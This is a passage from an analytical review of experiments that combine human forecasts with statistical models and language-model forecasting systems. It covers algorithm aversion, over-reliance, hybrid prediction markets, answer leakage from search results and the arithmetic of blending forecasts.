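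SAGE could have measured the model's influence directly by asking each person for a forecast before and after showing them the model. This would also have kept an independent crowd forecast, which an algorithm could have combined with the model's using a weight suited to that crowd.

### Too little trust and too much

Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to prefer human advice to equally good advice from a machine. Abeliuk and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Dilek Önkal and colleagues in which people adjusted their forecasts less when advice was labeled as coming from a statistical model than when the same advice was labeled as coming from a human expert. Other research cited in both SAGE papers found that people are less forgiving of a mistake by an algorithm than of the same mistake by a person.

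One proposed remedy is to let people adjust the algorithm. Benjamin and colleagues tested this by giving the third group an adjustable model, but people hardly used the remedy, so it couldn't do much.

People are not always averse to algorithms. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found in three online experiments that people relied more on algorithms than on other people as a task became harder. SAGE's volunteers, however, gave the model slightly less weight on difficult questions. This could have been sensible, since the model may have been less useful on those questions.

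The opposite problem is over-reliance, or following a machine's bad advice. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested for it by giving some forecasters a deliberately bad LLM assistant. In November 2023, 991 people answered six numerical questions, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to follow good forecasting practice. Another could consult the same LLM with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker LLM that was instructed not to give forecasts.

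The biased assistant made very inaccurate forecasts, overestimating the number of migrants by 471% and the number of new AI papers by 322%. Yet its users' errors across the six questions were 28% smaller than the control group's, compared with 24% smaller for users of the good assistant.

One question, about bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power on its network, had a large effect on this result. Many people seem to have answered with a number closer to bitcoin's price in dollars. Users of the biased assistant gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the right answer. The next table leaves this question out and scales the errors so that the questions are comparable; lower errors are better.

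| Assistant | Average error of individuals | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker LLM, no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good practice | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, biased | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The biased assistant reduced the average individual error by about 30% but nearly doubled the error of the crowd's median forecast. This is likely because people without forecasting help gave some answers that were far too high and others that were far too low, which had little effect on the median. The biased assistant prevented many of those answers but pulled the typical answer in the wrong direction. The good assistant reduced both errors, so giving everyone in a crowd the same advice doesn't always make the crowd less accurate.

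This is probably the clearest example of the trade-off in a forecasting experiment, but it is not conclusive. Schoenegger and colleagues left out the bitcoin question after seeing the results. With it included, the biased assistant also had the best median. Their description also leaves some doubt about whether they scored the median forecast or took the median of people's errors. If they took the median of errors, the last column shows that the typical individual did worse with the biased assistant, which would still be over-reliance.

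Every group in the trial had an LLM, and Schoenegger and colleagues didn't compare the assisted crowds with the assistants alone, so the trial can't show that people and an LLM together beat either alone. The assistants helped more skilled and less skilled forecasters about equally, unlike in SAGE, although the test of skill was very short.

The same conflict between individual and crowd accuracy appears in a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues. According to *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), the study found that AI advice can make individuals more accurate while reducing the wisdom of the crowd.

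### Assisted people against the better partner

Many more experiments have tested AI assistance outside forecasting. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

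| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Combination and people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination and the better partner | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people using AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

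One study used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so people would have done better to copy the AI every time. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

These tasks resemble individual forecasting more than crowd forecasting. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as SAGE's users did. But about 85% of the results came from choosing among fixed options, and many tasks, such as identifying birds, already had a correct answer. The experiments also mostly compared the AI with individuals, and merging many people's forecasts can make up for the weakness of individual ones, as it did with the US covid-19 forecasts. The results therefore provide much evidence on whether a person can use a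 model well, but little on how a crowd changes when everyone sees the same model, or on blends made by an algorithm.

Whether people can learn from feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the same 74 papers. idw's summary of the work, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), reports that only 10 of the studies told participants the right answers as they went along. Combinations tended to beat the better partner when people got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, but did clearly worse than the better partner when people got explanations without feedback. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Forecasters often get feedback only months later, which makes it harder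 to learn when a model is reliable.

Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 results also included the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The human checks on the agents' work were small, but the pattern closely matches the earlier one.

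The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. In forecasting, a model could estimate the base rate and a person could judge whether the present case is different. But dividing the work can still fail if the model's part is wrong and nobody can correct it, as with the UK forecasts of covid-19 deaths based on the reproduction number.

### Small teams in Berkeley

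*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study with 78 people in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI and fourteen could use one of four LLMs. Each team discussed ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each member then made a forecast. Ming afterwards grouped the people with AI by how they had used it. The scores are on the 0-to-1 Brier scale.

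| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four LLMs | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Ming emphasises the nine people who reasoned with the AI, who on average scored better than any of the four LLMs. They tended to be more curious, more intellectually humble and better at seeing other people's perspectives. But the average score for all 42 people with AI was about 0.136, only slightly better than for people without it and far worse than for the AI alone. Even the best group did no better than the market price.

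Picking out a successful group after the fact is also risky. Ming describes the comparisons between styles as descriptive, and nine people on a few teams are not nine independent tests. Some of the numbers are also strange. People who mostly adopted the AI's answers scored 0.104, even though the worst of the four LLMs scored 0.071. The nine who checked their own guesses would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Ming is planning a larger replication, which will be more informative if it assigns people to a way of working in advance.

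### Trading against the machine

In a shared market, people and programs trade on the same price. People therefore see the programs' forecasts only mixed with everyone else's in that price, and they can trade to move it back if they disagree. Chakravorti and colleagues tested this arrangement by forecasting whether 30 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies.

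Their programs had learned from 402 earlier replications. Each program represented one of these studies and specialised in buying either "will replicate" or "will not replicate" contracts. Its decision to trade depended on the price and on whether a new paper was similar enough to its own study on 41 features, such as the strength of the statistical evidence and details of the authors and journal.

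Ninety-seven researchers took part in 12-hour markets in April 2023. They had the papers two days in advance and $25 to trade on each finding. All 30 findings had an artificial market, in which only programs traded, and a hybrid market. The 15 findings in economics, sociology and psychology also had a human-only market.

Chakravorti and colleagues report average absolute errors on those 15 findings of 0.443 for the human markets, 0.453 for the hybrid markets and 0.484 for the artificial ones. Brier scores, on the 0-to-1 scale, can also be calculated from the closing prices. One human price in sociology is listed as 0.23 but is labeled as a prediction of successful replication. The correct figure is probably 0.77, because that was the hybrid price for the same finding and the other four human prices in sociology were within 0.04 of the hybrid ones. The table gives the scores using each figure.

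| Forecast | With 0.23 | With 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Human market | 0.244 | 0.208 |
| Artificial market | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| Hybrid market | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Average of human and artificial prices | 0.239 | 0.223 |

The hybrid market did worse than the human market in both versions, and worse than answering 50% every time. Across all 30 findings, the hybrid market scored 0.246 and the artificial market 0.249, nearly a tie. Seventeen of the findings replicated, so giving each one a 57% chance would also have scored 0.246, although nobody knew that rate in advance.

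Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in a public review, *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, that the artificial market predicted success for all 30 findings, with prices between about 0.62 and 0.76. Beating it is therefore weak evidence for a hybrid. They also object to the conclusion that hybrid markets consistently matched or outperformed the others, because the human market was clearly better in psychology. With only five findings per field and no estimates of uncertainty, the rankings within fields could easily be due to chance.

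A simple average of the separate human and artificial prices would have beaten the hybrid market whichever human price is correct. If the human price was 0.23, the average would also have beaten both the human and artificial markets. If it was 0.77, the human market was so far ahead that no blend with the artificial market could have improved on it. Fifteen findings are too few to show which arrangement is better, but running the markets separately at least made the comparison possible.

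## Language models as the machine partner

Time-series models could answer fewer than half of the HFC's questions, because the rest had no data series. An LLM that can search the news can attempt almost any of them, including whether Theresa May would leave office.

An LLM is less independent of the crowd than a time-series model is. An ARIMA model uses only past values, while an LLM draws on much the same articles as the people in the crowd and will often miss the same things. The LLM's input may also include the crowd's forecast, either from news coverage or because the researchers supplied it. The LLM's forecast is then already a hybrid, and blending it with the crowd's forecast counts the crowd twice.

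LLMs are also harder to test on old questions. With ARIMA, a researcher only has to cut off the data at the forecast date. An LLM may have learned the outcome in training or may find it in a search result, and a leaked answer makes any blend look better than it is. All Brier scores below are on the 0-to-1 scale.

### A small gain in 2024

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first systems to come close to the accuracy of a human crowd. The system searched for news articles, summarised the most relevant ones, asked two versions of GPT-4 for three forecasts each, and averaged the forecasts after trimming the extremes. GPT-4 is very old by the standards of late 2026, but the paper includes a good test of combining the system's forecasts with the crowd's.

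Halawi and colleagues tested a language model system on 914 yes/no questions from five forecasting platforms. The system scored 0.179 and the platforms' crowds scored 0.149, where lower is better. The researchers used earlier questions to choose the weights for a blend, 80% for the crowd and 20% for the system. The blend scored 0.146, better than either alone.

These scores determine the disagreement *D*. The weighted average of the two sources' scores is 0.8 × 0.149 + 0.2 × 0.179 = 0.155. The blend scored 0.009 better than that, and by the identity this difference equals 0.8 × 0.2 × *D*, so *D* is about 0.056. A blend could beat the crowd because *D* is larger than the accuracy gap of 0.030. The best weight on the system would have been about 23%, so the 20% that Halawi and colleagues used was nearly ideal, but it improved on the crowd's score by only 0.003. Equal weights would have scored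 about 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd alone.

The gain depended on giving the model news articles. Without articles or extra training, GPT-4 scored 0.206 and its blend with the crowd scored 0.150. Assuming the same blend weights, *D* rose to about 0.065, but mostly because GPT-4 made larger errors, and the gap between its score and the crowd's grew to 0.057.

The blend helped most when the crowd was unsure. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the crowd scored 0.240, the system 0.238 and the blend 0.233. About half of all forecasts were in this range, so an improvement of 0.007 on them could account for the entire overall gain. Dominus's analysis of ForecastBench also suggested blending only on such questions.

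The system didn't receive the crowd's forecasts on the test questions, but it had learned from crowd forecasts on earlier ones. For the extra training, Halawi and colleagues kept only GPT-4 and Claude forecasts that beat the crowd and were within 15 percentage points of it, then averaged each one with the crowd's forecast. This probably made the system's forecasts more like a crowd's and so reduced *D*.

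The LLMs couldn't have memorised the outcomes, because every test question opened after their training data ended. The articles could still have revealed some outcomes, because Halawi and colleagues searched news archives by date after the events had happened.

### Liquid markets in 2025

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten LLM agents search the news and forecast independently. Another agent then looks for points of disagreement and runs more searches to settle them. Finally, the system extremizes the result with an exponent of about 1.73, because LLMs tend to hedge.

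One test used 322 busy prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025, with forecasts at five dates for each. The system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A blend that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone. These scores imply a *D* of about 0.044, nearly three times the 0.015 gap between the system's score and the market's.

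Alur and colleagues scored each forecast using weights fitted to all the others. Combining two sources requires estimating only one weight, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the gain. The 95% confidence interval for the system's weight ran from 12% to 47%. The true uncertainty is probably larger if the interval treats five forecasts on the same market as independent.

On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, blending seemed to do nothing. The system scored 0.075, and blending it with the market price worsened this to 0.079. But 0.075 is the score of a version of the system that had already seen the price, as another of Alur and colleagues' comparisons makes clear:

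| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| LLM system without the price | 0.085 |
| LLM system with the price | 0.075 |

Combining the two sources helped here, and only adding the market price a second time failed to improve the forecast. These differences are uncertain because there were so few questions. Even the superforecasters' lead over the market, 0.074 against 0.096, had a p-value of 0.07.

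Alur and colleagues don't say whether the system had access to market prices in the test on liquid markets. If it did, the weight of a third is hard to interpret, but the blend was still more accurate than the price alone.

Leaked answers would be a more serious problem. Suppose the system found the answers to some questions and gave them with certainty, and the blend gained nothing on the rest. On the leaked questions, the blend would move a third of the way from the market price to the right answer, which removes more than half of the squared error. Leaks on about 8% of the questions would be enough to produce the whole gain of 0.005.

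Some evidence counts against this. Alur and colleagues estimate that only 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they removed every forecast that an automated check had flagged, the system's score changed by less than 0.001, but they ran that test on ForecastBench, not on the liquid markets.

Alur and colleagues also ran the system on open markets in August 2025, without showing it the prices. On the 64 markets that soon closed, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to tell the two apart. This is evidence that the system could forecast without leaked information, but they didn't score a blend of its forecasts and the market prices.

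### Search results from the future

Date filters can fail badly. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four search services returned for open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi, repeating the searches every two days for two weeks from September 2026. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers searched again for 60 of the questions, asking only for pages published before the original search date. The table shows how often the results revealed the answer and how well the LLM Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from them.

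| Search results | Questions with the answer revealed | Gemini's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded live, from Tavily | 10% | 0.224 |
| Searched later, Tavily | 60% | 0.137 |
| Searched later, Exa | 92% | 0.080 |
| Searched later, Serper | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% for live results consists mostly of false alarms and answers that were already public. The later searches failed for several reasons. For example, a website may replace a match preview with the final score but keep the original date, and Exa's filter let through pages with no date.

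With Exa's search results, Gemini looked far more accurate than any market, mostly because it could read the answers in them. Leakage may have been much lower in the studies by Halawi and colleagues and by Alur and colleagues, since they used different search systems and Alur and colleagues blocked some pages known to leak answers. But gains of 0.003 and 0.005 are small enough that they need confirmation from live tests.

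### A live test without a gain

ForecastGym provides such a test. Tao and colleagues removed any recorded search results that showed the question's market price, and four LLMs forecast from the rest. All four came out before the questions opened, so they couldn't have learned the outcomes in training.

At the last collection date before each event, the average of the four LLMs' forecasts scored 0.219 and the market price scored 0.176. An equal-weight blend scored 0.189, and one with 80% of the weight on the market scored 0.179. The implied *D* is about 0.034, smaller than the 0.043 gap between the LLM and market scores, so no blend of the two could have beaten the market on these questions. Over all collection dates, the gap and *D* were about equal, and the 80% blend scored almost the same as the market.

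The next table compares this result with the two earlier ones, using the best blend that each study reported.

| Test | Crowd | LLM | Gap | Implied *D* | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five platforms, 2024 study | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.146 |
| Liquid markets, 2025 | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.106 |
| Live test, 2026, last date | 0.176 | 0.219 | 0.043 | 0.034 | 0.179 |
| Live test, 2026, all dates | 0.199 | 0.224 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.200 |

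The questions and systems differ across this table, so the falling *D* doesn't show that LLMs are becoming more like crowds. Tao and colleagues, for instance, left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%, so their questions were harder.

The live test is also small, with 144 settled questions. The standard error of the gap is roughly 0.013, larger than the 0.009 by which the gap exceeded *D*. So another set of questions could easily favour a blend, though probably not by much.

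A stronger LLM system might also have scored better. The LLMs in the main comparison were not their developers' strongest, and each gave a single answer from a fixed set of search results. Alur and colleagues' system instead used ten agents that could follow up on what they found. Changing only the search service shifted Gemini's score by up to 0.043, as much as the gap between the LLMs and the market.

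Tao and colleagues also gave Gemini the market price. This cut the gap between its forecasts and the market's by about half, much as an equal-weight blend of the two would. Gemini's score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

### What traders knew and the articles didn't

One ForecastGym question was about an album's first-week sales. Every search service returned articles projecting 46,000 units or fewer, but market traders put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000. The traders were probably following sales or streaming data that the articles didn't include.

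The LLMs were ahead of the market on another question, about whether a product's Metascore, an average of critics' reviews, would be above 90. Scores above that level appeared online the day after release, and the LLMs raised their forecasts sharply while the market stayed below 50%. A blend needs some cases where the market is ahead and some where the LLMs are, and in this test the market was ahead more often.

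Tao and colleagues asked an LLM that knew the outcomes to explain the worst misses. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading, though misreading could still cause large errors. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week, when traffic limits allowed at most 226. The LLMs had all read about the limits, but three of them put the chance at between 43% and 60%, while the market put it at 6%.

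Almost none of the gap came from ordinary sports bets, on which the LLMs were within 0.004 of the market. Halawi and colleagues had found the same gap on sports, 0.175 against 0.171, and a much larger one on arts and recreation, 0.221 against 0.146. It therefore makes sense to give an LLM more weight on sports than on album sales. The gain from combining forecasts on sports could still be small, because two forecasters who read the same team news and statistics may not disagree much.

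### Ranking new ventures

When people and LLMs have the same information, adding a person can make the forecast worse. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked both to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Both worked from the same 500-word summaries, which left out each project's name and the amount raised so far, so the forecasts couldn't draw on what backers had already pledged. The projects launched after the LLMs' training ended, and all predictions were made while fundraising was still open, so the outcomes could not have leaked.

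Csaszar and colleagues scored each ranking by its correlation with the final one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. Three people with MBA training and business or investment experience scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and a crowd of 346 managers scored 0.19. Combining Gemini with the best of the three people gave 0.67, worse than Gemini alone.

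The identity for Brier scores doesn't apply to rankings, but a similar calculation does. If two rankings have correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the outcome and *c* with each other, giving them equal weight produces a correlation of about

(*r*₁ + *r*₂)/√(2(1 + *c*))

A result of 0.67 implies that *c* was about 0.58. The combination would have beaten Gemini only if *c* had been below about 0.29. At 0.58, even the best weights would have added almost nothing. A real investor might have met the founders or tried the product, but the shared summaries removed that advantage.

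This is weak evidence against combining in general. With 30 projects, even the difference between 0.74 and 0.45 had a p-value of 0.06, so the drop from 0.74 to 0.67 could easily be chance. Csaszar and colleagues also picked Gemini as the best of about 20 LLMs after seeing the results, which makes the LLM alone look better than it should.

The managers' crowd was also better than its correlation suggests. Its top five picks raised 85% as much money as the five most successful projects, compared with 50% for the best individual's picks. It ranked the mediocre projects poorly, but their order matters less to an investor. A combination of the crowd and an LLM might therefore look better if judged by the money its picks raised.

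### A crowd of LLMs

Averaging several LLMs' forecasts is cheaper than recruiting people, but LLMs can't replace a human crowd if they all make the same mistakes. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six LLMs on 3,000 Polymarket questions without giving them any news. The average correlation between two LLMs' squared errors was 0.42 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on those that resolved on or after 30 June 2025. Three of the LLMs had training data that ran past that June date, so they may have seen some of the later outcomes. In ForecastGym, the average of four LLMs' forecasts was no more accurate than the best LLM's.

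*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared 15 LLMs with Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The LLMs had no web access and didn't see the market's prices. On 208 questions, their average forecast scored 0.266, worse than answering 50% every time. The market price in August 2025, when the newest LLM's training ended, scored 0.132.

That comparison favours the market, because most of the LLMs had older training data. But when Douven compared each LLM with the market price on the date its training ended, the LLM's score was still 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's.

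Douven didn't blend the LLMs with the market. By the identity, a blend could have beaten the August price only if *D* was larger than 0.134, meaning the two forecasts typically differed by at least 37 percentage points. A gap that large is possible, but most of it would come from the LLMs' mistakes, so any gain from blending would probably be tiny.

Leakage affected these results too. For LLMs whose training data overlapped with the questions, the share of correct answers was 5 to 26 percentage points higher on questions that resolved before training ended. On 94 questions that resolved after every LLM's training had ended, the average forecast scored only 0.313.

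Douven improved this to 0.241 by fitting weights to earlier questions, with negative weights for nine of the LLMs. A much simpler formula, based on the difference between two LLMs' forecasts, scored 0.243. Douven takes this as evidence that the LLMs' errors complement each other. But that formula can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Much of the improvement could come from avoiding confident mistakes.

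### Level scores in late 2026

The best forecasting systems are now far more accurate than LLMs working from memory. On Metaculus, the team of top bots trailed the team of professionals by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson reports that the gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

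This fits the likely parity on ForecastBench that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, with people second and third. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. AI systems finished the contest first and second, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

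Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much the ForecastBench result means. It raises the good question of whether the top systems forecast independently or repackage market prices, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer. It notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices, and that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from a data series.

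Independence matters even more when the sources are equally accurate, because the best possible gain is then *D*/4, which depends only on how much they disagree.

| Typical difference between forecasts | *D* | Gain from an equal-weight blend |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.0025 | 0.0006 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 20 percentage points | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Blending an LLM's forecasts with the market's adds almost no accuracy if the LLM copies the market. If both sets of forecasts have the same average and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a correlation of 0.994 implies a *D* of about 0.001 and a gain of less than 0.0003. An equally accurate system that reached its forecasts independently could improve the blend much more.

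People and bots can tie by making the same forecasts or by being right on different questions, so a tie doesn't show which happened. The high error correlation that Byun and Wilder found on ForecastBench doesn't show this either, because the questions had yes/no outcomes.

Wilson's p-value of 0.935 for a difference of 0.26 points implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the two teams' scores must have differed considerably from question to question, with neither team always ahead. A blend can beat both sources under those conditions, but the size of the gain depends on the forecasts. Anyone who has both teams' forecasts could measure it without another tournament by averaging the two forecasts for each question and scoring the result.
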